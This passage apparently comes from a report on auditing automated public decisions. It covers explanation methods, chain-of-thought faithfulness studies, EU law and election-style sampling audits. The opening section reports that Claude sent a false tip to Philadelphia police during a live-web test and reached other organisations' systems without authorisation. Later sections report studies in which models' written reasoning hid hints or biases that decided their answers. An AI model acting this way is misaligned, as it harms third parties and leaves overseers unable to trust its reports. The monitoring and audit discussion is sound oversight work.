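The cause of those first 72 days remains unestablished. There is a plausible explanation in ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without internet access, and only later extended the review to tests on live websites. The Philadelphia test was of the later kind, so its transcript may simply have been far back in the queue. That would still not explain why nobody was reading such transcripts routinely. For the last nine days, ITmedia's account offers a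 more direct reason, which is that Anthropic finished its technical checks before it notified the police. (ITmedia dates the notification to 8 October.)

The unread transcript was still useful, because the tip had no name or contact details, and without the transcript it is hard to see how anyone would have traced it to Claude. The website also held an independent record. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that once the police knew what to look for, they found the submission there, marked as spam and never forwarded. Outsiders can't so easily check transcripts against independent records in the other cases, because Anthropic's report does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

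However, the log did not limit the harm while nobody was reading it. The harm was limited mostly by luck, because a spam filter kept the tip from reaching a detective. If a detective had received it, the investigation could have gone wrong for ten weeks while the explanation sat on Anthropic's servers.

An earlier review had shown how hard it is to read logs on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

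Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, so software has to do most of the reading. Claude is from the same family as the models under review, and outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

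Another approach is to block an action before it happens instead of reading about it later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia test was meant to use live web pages, so the internet-access trigger might not have caught it. Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic tested its newer safeguards, they blocked every case in the October report. The company already knew about those cases, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that the safeguards work reliably.

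The housing office has a much easier task, with only 405 refusals to check and three payslips for each. An official can read each entry before the refusal goes out, and if the letter gives the three amounts, the applicant can check them within days.

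## Following one decision back to the principle behind it

Even a complete and unaltered record only lists facts. To find out whether the city refused the June household under its by-law, someone has to trace the letter back to the rule. How far they get depends on what contributed to the decision: a written rule, a statistical model or a language model.

### Recomputing a written rule

The income limit is the easy case, because a person can redo everything the grant software did. The sum is worth doing twice, once with the amounts in the log and once with the amounts on the payslips.

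| Source of the amounts | March | April | May | Average | Result under the 2,100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2,050 | 2,050 | 2,710 | 2,270 | Refuse |
| Payslips | 2,050 | 2,050 | 2,170 | 2,090 | Grant |

The first sum matches the city's average, so the software applied the limit correctly to the amounts it received. The second gives a different result, so one of those amounts must be wrong. Someone who used only the payslips would learn that the refusal was a mistake, but not which part of the procedure to complain about.

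A citizen can trace the limit to section 4 of the by-law and then to the council's vote, where the minutes may record why the council chose 2,100 euros. The tracing stops there because nobody can recompute a political choice. The only preparation a citizen needs is to know where the city publishes its minutes.

Recomputing can also uncover a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose another household's payslips add up to 6,300.60 euros, an average of 2,100.20. Software that rounds to whole euros before comparing would grant the aid, and software that doesn't round would refuse it. If the by-law doesn't mention rounding, a programmer has decided the matter. Civio's eligibility checker exposed errors in much the same way in BOSCO, the Spanish program for electricity discounts.

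### A score that anyone can add up

The invented city also checks applications for fraud. An application gets 2 points for each recent change of address and 3 points if a document arrived late. If it has 6 points or more, an official investigates the household before the city pays. A household that recently moved twice and sent a document late has 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 points, so an official investigates it.

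With one fewer move, it would have had 5 points and would not have been investigated. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ to change the decision. Anyone who has the list of points can check it.

A second counterfactual for the same household is that the score would have been 4 if the document had arrived on time. Both explanations are true, and the city can choose which one to send. The household can't act on the first, because it can't undo a move, but from the second it can learn to post its documents earlier next time. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) makes the same distinction for credit applicants, who can't become younger but may be able to cancel a credit card. The city might also prefer the second explanation for a worse reason, because it blames the applicant, so the household should ask for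 both.

Counterfactuals can also mislead. A household with three moves and a late document has 9 points. Sending the document on time would have left it with 6, which is still enough for an investigation. The city could truthfully write that the late document made no difference to the outcome, even though it supplied a third of the points.

The list of points explains the investigation but doesn't justify it. If the city promises to investigate only where there are specific signs of fraud, somebody must have had grounds for treating a change of address as such a sign. If an official chose the weights, those grounds should be in a memo that a lay auditor can read. If software derived the weights from past cases, the auditor has to look at those cases, and no single file can show whether frequent movers cheat more often or are just poorer.

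### Dividing a result among many inputs

Real scores may use hundreds of features that affect one another, so there is no list of points to print. Feature attribution methods are meant to supply something similar by giving each input a number for its estimated contribution to the result.

A widely used method calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the result. For the decision to investigate the household with 7 points, there are only two orders. If the moves are added first, the score is 4, and adding the late document changes the decision. If the late document is added first, the score is 3, and adding the moves changes the decision. On average, each input gets half the credit.

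That differs from the answer in the list of points, where the moves count for 4 and the document for 3. Changing the comparison produces a third answer. Suppose a typical applicant has moved once and sent everything on time, for a total of 2 points. Compared with that applicant, this household has one extra move, worth 2 points, and a late document, worth 3.

| What the method divides up | Moves | Late document |
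|---|---|---|
| 7 points, compared with no moves and no delay | 4 | 3 |
| The 5 points above a typical applicant | 2 | 3 |
| The decision to investigate | one half | one half |

Depending on the calculation, the main reason for the decision is the moves, the late document, or neither. None of the calculations contains a mistake, but they address different questions about the decision.

LIME works differently. It builds a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case at hand and reads the weights off the simple model, so its answer depends on how well the imitation fits. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared leading methods on real data and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and the paper found no principled way in which practitioners settled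 them. An applicant who receives a single chart can't tell whether another method would have put a different reason at the top.

Even an undisputed chart may not help anyone notice a wrong decision. Suppose the city told the June household that income accounted for 100% of its refusal. That would be true but wouldn't reveal the mistake, because how much an input mattered doesn't show whether its value is right. Stating "May income: 2,710 euros" would be far more useful.

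The experimental evidence is discouraging, although it comes from analysts, who have more training than most applicants. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 cases in which analysts worked with a model's output and Shapley-based explanations. The explanations didn't improve the analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident. This is dangerous in an audit, because a confident reader has less reason to go back to the payslip.

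In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged several kinds of explanation against EU data protection law. One called a chart of Shapley values "too difficult for me", and two others thought such charts could mislead. A more hopeful comment was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because the chart at least shows them where to ask further questions.

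Neither study tested lay auditors, but it would be surprising if they read the charts better than analysts do.

### What a language model writes about its reasons

A language model can give reasons in fluent prose. Many models write a chain of thought, working through a problem step by step before answering. This text may not be an accurate decision trace, even if it reads like one.

A model produces an answer through a very large calculation, and its written reasons are part of the output of that calculation. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Written reasoning can be at least partly faithful. Each new word depends on the text so far, so a sum that the model works out in its reasoning can determine the answer. However, the text may not mention everything that affected the answer.

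Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark about which answer the user favours. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

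Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion but only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

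These percentages are inexact because someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

What an auditor can learn also depends on which text they see. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the working text mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't, so a city that keeps only the final answer discards much of the evidence about why the model gave it. In another 11.8%, neither text mentioned the hint, so even an auditor who has both can't treat an omission as proof that something had no influence.

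*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave when nobody is trying to trick them with a planted hint. It used 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions that have opposite answers. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly about the hemispheres. But it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example printed in the paper, the model argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

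Each argument looks reasonable on its own, and only comparing them reveals that the model changed its standards to suit the answer. Such cases were much rarer than unacknowledged hints, making up 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show that the stated reasoning can be trusted, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. The researchers also considered a more innocent explanation for the inconsistencies, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls.

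### Hidden factors in loan decisions

The experiment closest to a housing office used loan applications, along with job and university applications. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) produced pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and gave them to seven models. They looked for factors that shifted the models' decisions but rarely appeared in the reasons the models gave.

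In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither answer mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed the decision, its reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time.

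Across the three tasks, the hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some came from writing style. Both versions of Gemma 3 tested approved loan applications more often when the tone was formal, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, without giving tone as a reason. An applicant can't discover this from the rejection letter, even if the letter carefully explains the debts.

The method has weaknesses. A language model wrote the altered applications, and some alterations may have changed more than intended. A filter removed 42% of the proposed factors, partly for that reason, but it may have missed some faulty ones. The researchers also stress that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily illegitimate. When they tested the method on models they had secretly instructed to be biased, it found 85% of the hidden biases, so it probably misses some real ones too.

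A model's mention of a factor reveals little about whether that factor affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' demographics, in one case noting them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The only way to check is to change the demographics in the application and see whether the decision changes. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that older models stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions but slightly favoured women when they had to choose between candidates.

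### Testing a stated reason from outside and inside

So a stated reason is a testable claim. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which someone changes the input factor cited as decisive and runs the model again. If the stated reason was faithful, the answer should change in the way the reasoning implies.

Suppose the city's model advises officials on letters about hardship and writes that it gave a household priority because a child has asthma. The city can delete the sentence about asthma and run the letter several more times, because the output varies. If the household keeps its priority every time, the asthma wasn't decisive. A tenants' association needs no preparation to suggest which sentence to change, but only someone with access to the city's system can run the test.

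Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a model represent and do, provides another kind of evidence. In the experiment with the river and the salt flat, the researchers found signs in the model's internal state that it was leaning towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that internal representations of applicants' demographics help cause biases like the ones they observed.

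Such findings can show that written reasoning leaves something out, but they can't yet show that it is complete. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a review, notes that even when written reasoning matches selected internal signals, the match may cover only part of the calculation. This work also takes professional skill and access to the model's internals, and a city that rents its model from a supplier usually has neither.

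Most of the models in these experiments date from early 2026 or before, and the rates for current models may be quite different. A lay auditor can't simply look up the current rates because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

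A better design can avoid part of the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a small computer program, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer came about because running it produced the answer, though the translation can still be wrong. Similarly, in the housing grant, the language model only reads the amounts, and anyone can recompute the rest. This isn't possible for a question such as how much hardship a letter describes.

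### When a good reason is enough

None of this may seem to matter as long as the reason is good. People don't fully know their own motives either, and an appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons without investigating what the judge was thinking. Górski makes a similar argument about credit scoring, using the philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. On this view, a consumer needs a justification that stands up under the law, and a technical account of how the software works is often useless to them.

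That is right for decisions where the rule and the facts allow only one answer. If a model writes that a household qualifies because its payslips average 2,090 euros, anyone can check the payslips and the limit. If they confirm that the household qualifies, it should get the money, regardless of how the model produced that explanation.

Checking that a decision can be justified isn't enough when more than one answer would be defensible. A reviewer could have accepted both the rejection and the approval of the two loan applications, since each came with a respectable argument about the same debt. Only the comparison showed that religion had made the difference. The same problem arises with principles that leave room for judgement, such as a promise to consider individual circumstances. And if the law forbids a city to favour one religion, an auditor has to find out what caused the decision.

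Selection for a fraud investigation is another such case. The stated reason, a late document, may be true of every household on the list. But it doesn't explain why those households were chosen if hundreds of others were just as late and nobody investigated them.

Knowing what caused a decision also helps people repair the system. Suppose the model misreads a payslip of 2,900 euros as 9,200 for a household whose income is over the limit anyway. The refusal and the stated reason are both correct, but the same fault could lead to an eligible household being refused a grant.

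The comparison with judges also has limits. A lawyer can question an official about a suspicious decision and compare the answers with what colleagues remember. A model can be asked the same question, but its answer, like its original explanation, may not reflect how it reached the decision. A single model may also handle every application in the city, so an unstated preference for formal letters would affect all of them, whereas twenty officials would at least have different prejudices.

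### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law now addresses which kind of explanation people can demand. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

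CK asked how the agency had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and cited trade secrecy for withholding the rest. The information it sent, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it did not explain the result she had asked about.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had sent her nothing new. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert found that she needed, among other things, the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check this information, the expert said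 the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether people have a right to such information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. One side pointed out that the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the binding rights, taken together, require an explanation in practice.

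The Court of Justice decided that a person has the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must also be able to tell how the system used that data.

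A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court reasoned that a person must understand a decision to contest it, and few people could contest one using only a formula. An operator can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

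This is sensible, but it doesn't justify withholding formulas. The formula for the city's fraud check is one line long and is the clearest explanation available. For a complex score, a counterfactual is easier to understand than the formula but harder to verify, because the applicant has to trust whoever ran the calculation. It would be best to give the applicant a plain sentence and to give the formula to an expert of her choice.

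The Vienna court had worried that if people can't check an explanation, any company could send a false one. The Court of Justice addressed part of this problem by requiring the agency to explain how it reached the actual assessment, including why it differed from the flattering one CK had received. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. But the judgment doesn't say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

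A company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or finds that it contains other people's data, must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. This is much better than letting the company decide, but it means that an official may check the information for CK, which Germany's constitutional court wouldn't accept for an election.

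### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in CK's case concerns automated decisions, which the court described as decisions based solely on automated processing. The housing office could argue that its refusals are different because an official signs them. That argument is weak if the official signs without reviewing the file, but it might succeed if officials do review them.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a second right, which applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the text.

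| | GDPR, as the court reads it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data | The organisation that uses the system |
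| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | Exceptions in other laws; no effect where EU law already provides the right |

How much the system must have contributed is open to argument. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, but the matching recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If an official overrode or rechecked the output, the city can reasonably argue that it wasn't the main basis for the decision. The log for the June household shows no human change.

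The "main elements of the decision" should include the three amounts and the limit. The other half of the duty, explaining the system's role, can be met while telling people very little. "Software helps us to read your documents" describes the role, but nobody could use it to find the misread payslip. The Act also doesn't settle what a good explanation looks like. As Verma and colleagues note, it prescribes no particular techniques for making systems explainable. Górski warns that people may be told too little, such as only that a "black box" was involved, or too much, such as a list of weights with no connection to their situation. Górski also argues that Article 86 won't apply to consumer credit, because the EU's consumer credit directive already contains a right to an explanation.

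It isn't entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, and that the amendment postponed only certain sections of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to exist already. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a reluctant city could argue that it has no high-risk system until 2 December 2027. An applicant loses nothing by citing both laws in the same letter.

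### Could a language model's own account meet the court's test?

If the housing office pasted the June household's file into a language model and asked why the city refused the application, the reply would probably meet the court's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation better than most official letters do.

The model can't establish what was "actually applied", because it is writing a new text from the file and has no access to what happened in June. It may write that the household's average of 2,270 euros exceeded the limit, which repeats the record and its error. If the file lacked the average, the model might supply some other plausible reason. Like CK, the household would then have an explanation that did not come from the decision itself.

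Reasoning that the model wrote in June, while it was reading the payslips, would be better evidence, but the experiments with hints and loans show that such reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer. An operator that sends this reasoning to an applicant as the explanation is vouching for its accuracy without having checked it.

The court's suggestion about different data is no shortcut either if the model has to guess the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then asked each model what change to the case would reverse its prediction, and ran the altered case to see if it did.

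When the models could suggest any change, they were right about 97% of the time on the income questions, but the changes were often absurdly large. When asked what would raise a house's price above 1.5 million dollars, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the test allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the result, only 36% of the answers on the income questions worked. A household that followed such advice and reapplied would usually be refused again.

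These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict themselves better. The city doesn't need to rely on this, because it can calculate the counterfactual. Income for March and April came to 4,100 euros, and the limit for three months is 6,300, so the city could write, "We would have granted your application if your income in May had been 2,200 euros or less." The household, whose payslip for May shows 2,170, would see at once that something was wrong, even if the letter left out the 2,710.

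Advice on hardship letters involves no such sum. The city could run altered versions of the letter and report which changes affected the model's advice. This might satisfy the court, which asked for relevant information about the procedure, not an account of every cause. But the judgment concerned a credit score, so it is unclear how it applies to a language model. The tests would also cover only the changes somebody thought to try, and running them for each letter would be a lot of work. It would be simpler for an official to read the letter, decide, and sign a statement of reasons that the household can challenge, though the household would be no better off if the official merely copied the model's reasons.

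## Testing many decisions at once

Suppose the city replaces its short list of fraud points with a statistical score that software derived from past cases. A recent change of address still raises the score, as do dozens of other features, and an official investigates every application that scores above a fixed threshold. In one year, 1,000 households apply.

| | Recent movers | Others |
|---|---|---|
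| Applications | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged for investigation | 60 (30%) | 120 (15%) |
| Errors found among those flagged | 6 (10%) | 36 (30%) |

Each of the 180 flagged files contains a correctly calculated score above the threshold, so every decision trace passes the check. Yet the city flags movers twice as often as other applicants, and it finds errors a third as often when it investigates them.

The city seems too quick to suspect movers. It put 54 of the 200 movers (27%) through an investigation that found nothing, compared with 84 of the 800 others (10.5%). The difference in error rates between flagged movers and other flagged households is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two rates were really the same, a gap this wide would appear less than once in a hundred such years.

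But the figures don't prove that the score exaggerates the risk for movers. Suppose that 10% of households just over the threshold have errors, and 50% of those far over it, whether or not they have moved. If all 60 flagged movers were just over the threshold, investigators would find 6 errors among them. If 60 of the other flagged households were just over it and 60 were far over it, investigators would find 6 + 30 = 36 errors. These totals match the city's figures, even though a given score would indicate the same risk for movers as for everyone else. To rule this out, the auditor has to compare movers with other households that had similar scores, which is possible only if the city recorded the scores.

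The table also leaves out the errors in the 820 applications that nobody investigated. The city could estimate them by investigating a random sample of those households. An "error" may also be anything from a forged payslip to a wrong postcode.

Anyone can work out these percentages, but thinking of the second explanation takes some statistical experience. Whether the difference is acceptable depends on which principle the city promised to follow. If it promised to apply the same threshold to everyone, it has kept that promise. If it promised to act only on specific signs of fraud, a 10% success rate does little to justify treating a change of address as one.

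### How many files to check

To find wrong refusals, an auditor can check a random sample of refused files against the payslips. If a share *p* of all refusals is wrong, a refusal picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong refusal is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the decisions are faulty, a random sample of 59 files has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision. If 1% are faulty, the same chance requires 299 files. These sample sizes hold whether a city has ten thousand refusals or ten million. When the total is small, somewhat fewer files are enough. For example, if four of the 412 refusals in the mail room's posting book were wrong, a random sample of 217 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

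The rule of three applies the same arithmetic in reverse. If *n* random files contain no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For a hundred clean files, that limit is about 3%, so a city that made 10,000 decisions could still have made 300 wrong ones. "95% confident" means that if the true rate were higher than 3%, a clean sample of a hundred would occur less than one time in twenty.

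The auditor should draw the sample from the posting book, because the city's log has only 405 refusals and the seven unlogged households would have no chance of being selected from it. If the city has no trace for a selected letter, the auditor should count that as a fault. Election auditors similarly assume the worst about a selected ballot they can't find, as *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains.

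Volunteers can draw the sample themselves after a short briefing. They number the letters from 1 to 412 and roll three ten-sided dice, one for each digit, ignoring 000, repeats and anything above 412. Getting 59 letters takes about 150 throws. They use dice because people who try to pick files at random by eye tend to avoid thick folders and awkward cases.

A random sample of 59 applications won't reveal a pattern like the one among movers, because only about 12 would come from movers and the city would have flagged three or four of those.

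### Why complaints are not a sample

Suppose 20 of the 412 refusals are wrong, or about 5%. A tenants' association invites people to bring in their letters. Half of the wrongly refused households come, because they suspect a mistake, and so do 20 of the 392 others. The association now has 30 letters, ten of them from wrongly refused households. If it announced that a third of all refusals were wrong, its figure would be nearly seven times the true rate.

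The bias can also make errors look rarer than they are. People who speak little German, or who gave up after the first letter, may never come to the meeting, and the system may treat them worst. So even if none of the complaints led to a proven error, the city could still have made errors in other cases.

Complaints do show auditors where to look. If most of the ten wrong letters involve photographed payslips, the auditors can check more cases that involve them. Lindeman and Stark (2012) note that election auditors may also add targeted samples to a random one. Auditors should keep the two kinds of sample separate in the calculation, because only the random sample supports an estimate for all refusals.

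### Changing one attribute

Movers may differ from other applicants in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of moving. A paired test can, because the two applications differ in only one attribute, as they did in the experiment on religion and loans. If the results consistently differ, that attribute caused the difference.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran an external audit of this kind on 14 language models. They invented pairs of job candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. They showed each model 24,024 pairs, matched to about 6,000 real job advertisements, and allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

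GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, and those pairs contain no information about bias. In 953 pairs only the candidate with the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black name did. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs. If names had no effect, the 1,396 split pairs would divide like coin tosses, roughly 698 each way, and a result as lopsided as 953 to 443 would almost never occur. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

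None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, which Gao and colleagues consider no more acceptable than favouring white names. They describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models was from 2023. They tested the models with a short standard instruction, so a company's hiring software, with its own instructions and filters, might behave differently.

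For the city's fraud score, a paired test on moving would only confirm what is already known, that a move raises the score. A paired test on names would be more informative, but it would miss indirect effects. If immigrants move more often, the score could disadvantage them without using their names or origins. A group comparison would reveal this, so an auditor who suspects discrimination needs both methods.

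Outsiders could run these tests on language models because anyone can buy access to most of them. To test the housing office's system, they would need a test copy, since sending invented applications to a real office could be illegal. Volunteers could write the pairs and count how many get different results, but someone has to make the city provide the copy.

### Noise, luck and the order of the list

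A language model may answer the same question differently the next time. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 invented medical cases ten times each, unchanged. Two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7% of the time. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Someone who changes a patient's ethnicity, runs the case once more and gets a different answer may therefore be seeing only this random variation.

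Noise can also hide a real bias. Suppose the city's model gives a hardship letter priority in 50% of runs when it is signed with one name and in 60% when it is signed with another. If an auditor runs each version once, the results will differ half the time. Two runs of the first version also differ half the time, so the auditor can't detect the bias from the rate of disagreement. The auditor can detect it by comparing how often each name gets priority when the other doesn't. Over many pairs of runs, this happens for the second name in about 30% of pairs and for the first in about 20%.

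With thousands of different cases, one run of each version is enough to find an average bias, provided the auditor counts which version each difference favors, as Gao and colleagues did. An applicant who wants to know how the model treats her own letter needs many runs of both versions. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 50% rate from a 60% rate, she would need nearly 400 of each. Setting the model to choose its words without randomness reduces the noise, but in Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, one model that ran on a provider's servers still gave different answers to the same input.

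An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Where there is no bias, about one comparison in twenty will still pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race and sex, enough to produce about 69 false alarms. After the authors corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference remained significant.

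They do not claim this proves the models are fair. The smaller of their two studies could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points in decisions on opioid painkillers. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models and settings, the same white male patient got the high dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

Results can depend on details unrelated to the applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction, but being listed first helped candidates at least as much as any group's names did. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a 2026 protocol for auditing demographic bias, rerunning the test changed 0.52% of decisions, while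 swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73%. A good result for one layout or wording may not apply to another, so the auditor should test the exact version the office uses.

A system may also behave differently under test than in daily use, so auditors need records of live decisions as well as test results.

### A risk-limiting election audit

The best-developed method for checking many decisions with a small sample comes from American elections. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count until there is strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result.

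The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, and it can't overturn a correct one as long as the full hand count is accurate.

The paper ballots are the independent record. Voters marked them or at least had a chance to check them, so a fault in the machine's software can't alter them. Officials must first show that nobody has added, removed or changed any ballots. Without that evidence, Lindeman and Stark write, the audit "might be mere theater". Officials also prepare a manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box, and compare its total with the number of votes reported.

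The next step is to draw the ballots to check. In Georgia in May 2026, twenty participants each rolled a ten-sided die in a public session (Homan 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). The 20 digits form a seed, the starting number that a published program uses to calculate which ballots to check. Anyone can run the program with the same seed and get the same list. The ballots should be in a fixed order before anyone knows the seed. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) points out that a cheat could otherwise arrange for the audit to find only ballots that suit the cheat.

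Workers use the manifest to find a ballot. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, three boxes hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, so ballot 254 is the 24th in the second box.

The workers then compare the marks on each selected ballot with the machine's reading of it. For a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop after *n* ballots without an error if

*n* ≥ 4.8 / *m*

where *m* is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. If 10,000 people vote and the winner leads by 4,000 votes to 3,500, *m* is 5%, so 96 matching ballots are enough. If the machine has overstated the lead by one vote on one ballot, for instance by counting a spoiled ballot for the winner, the required number rises to 124. If it has given the winner a vote that belongs to the runner-up, it rises to 236, because a working machine should hardly ever do that. Errors that hurt the winner reduce the number.

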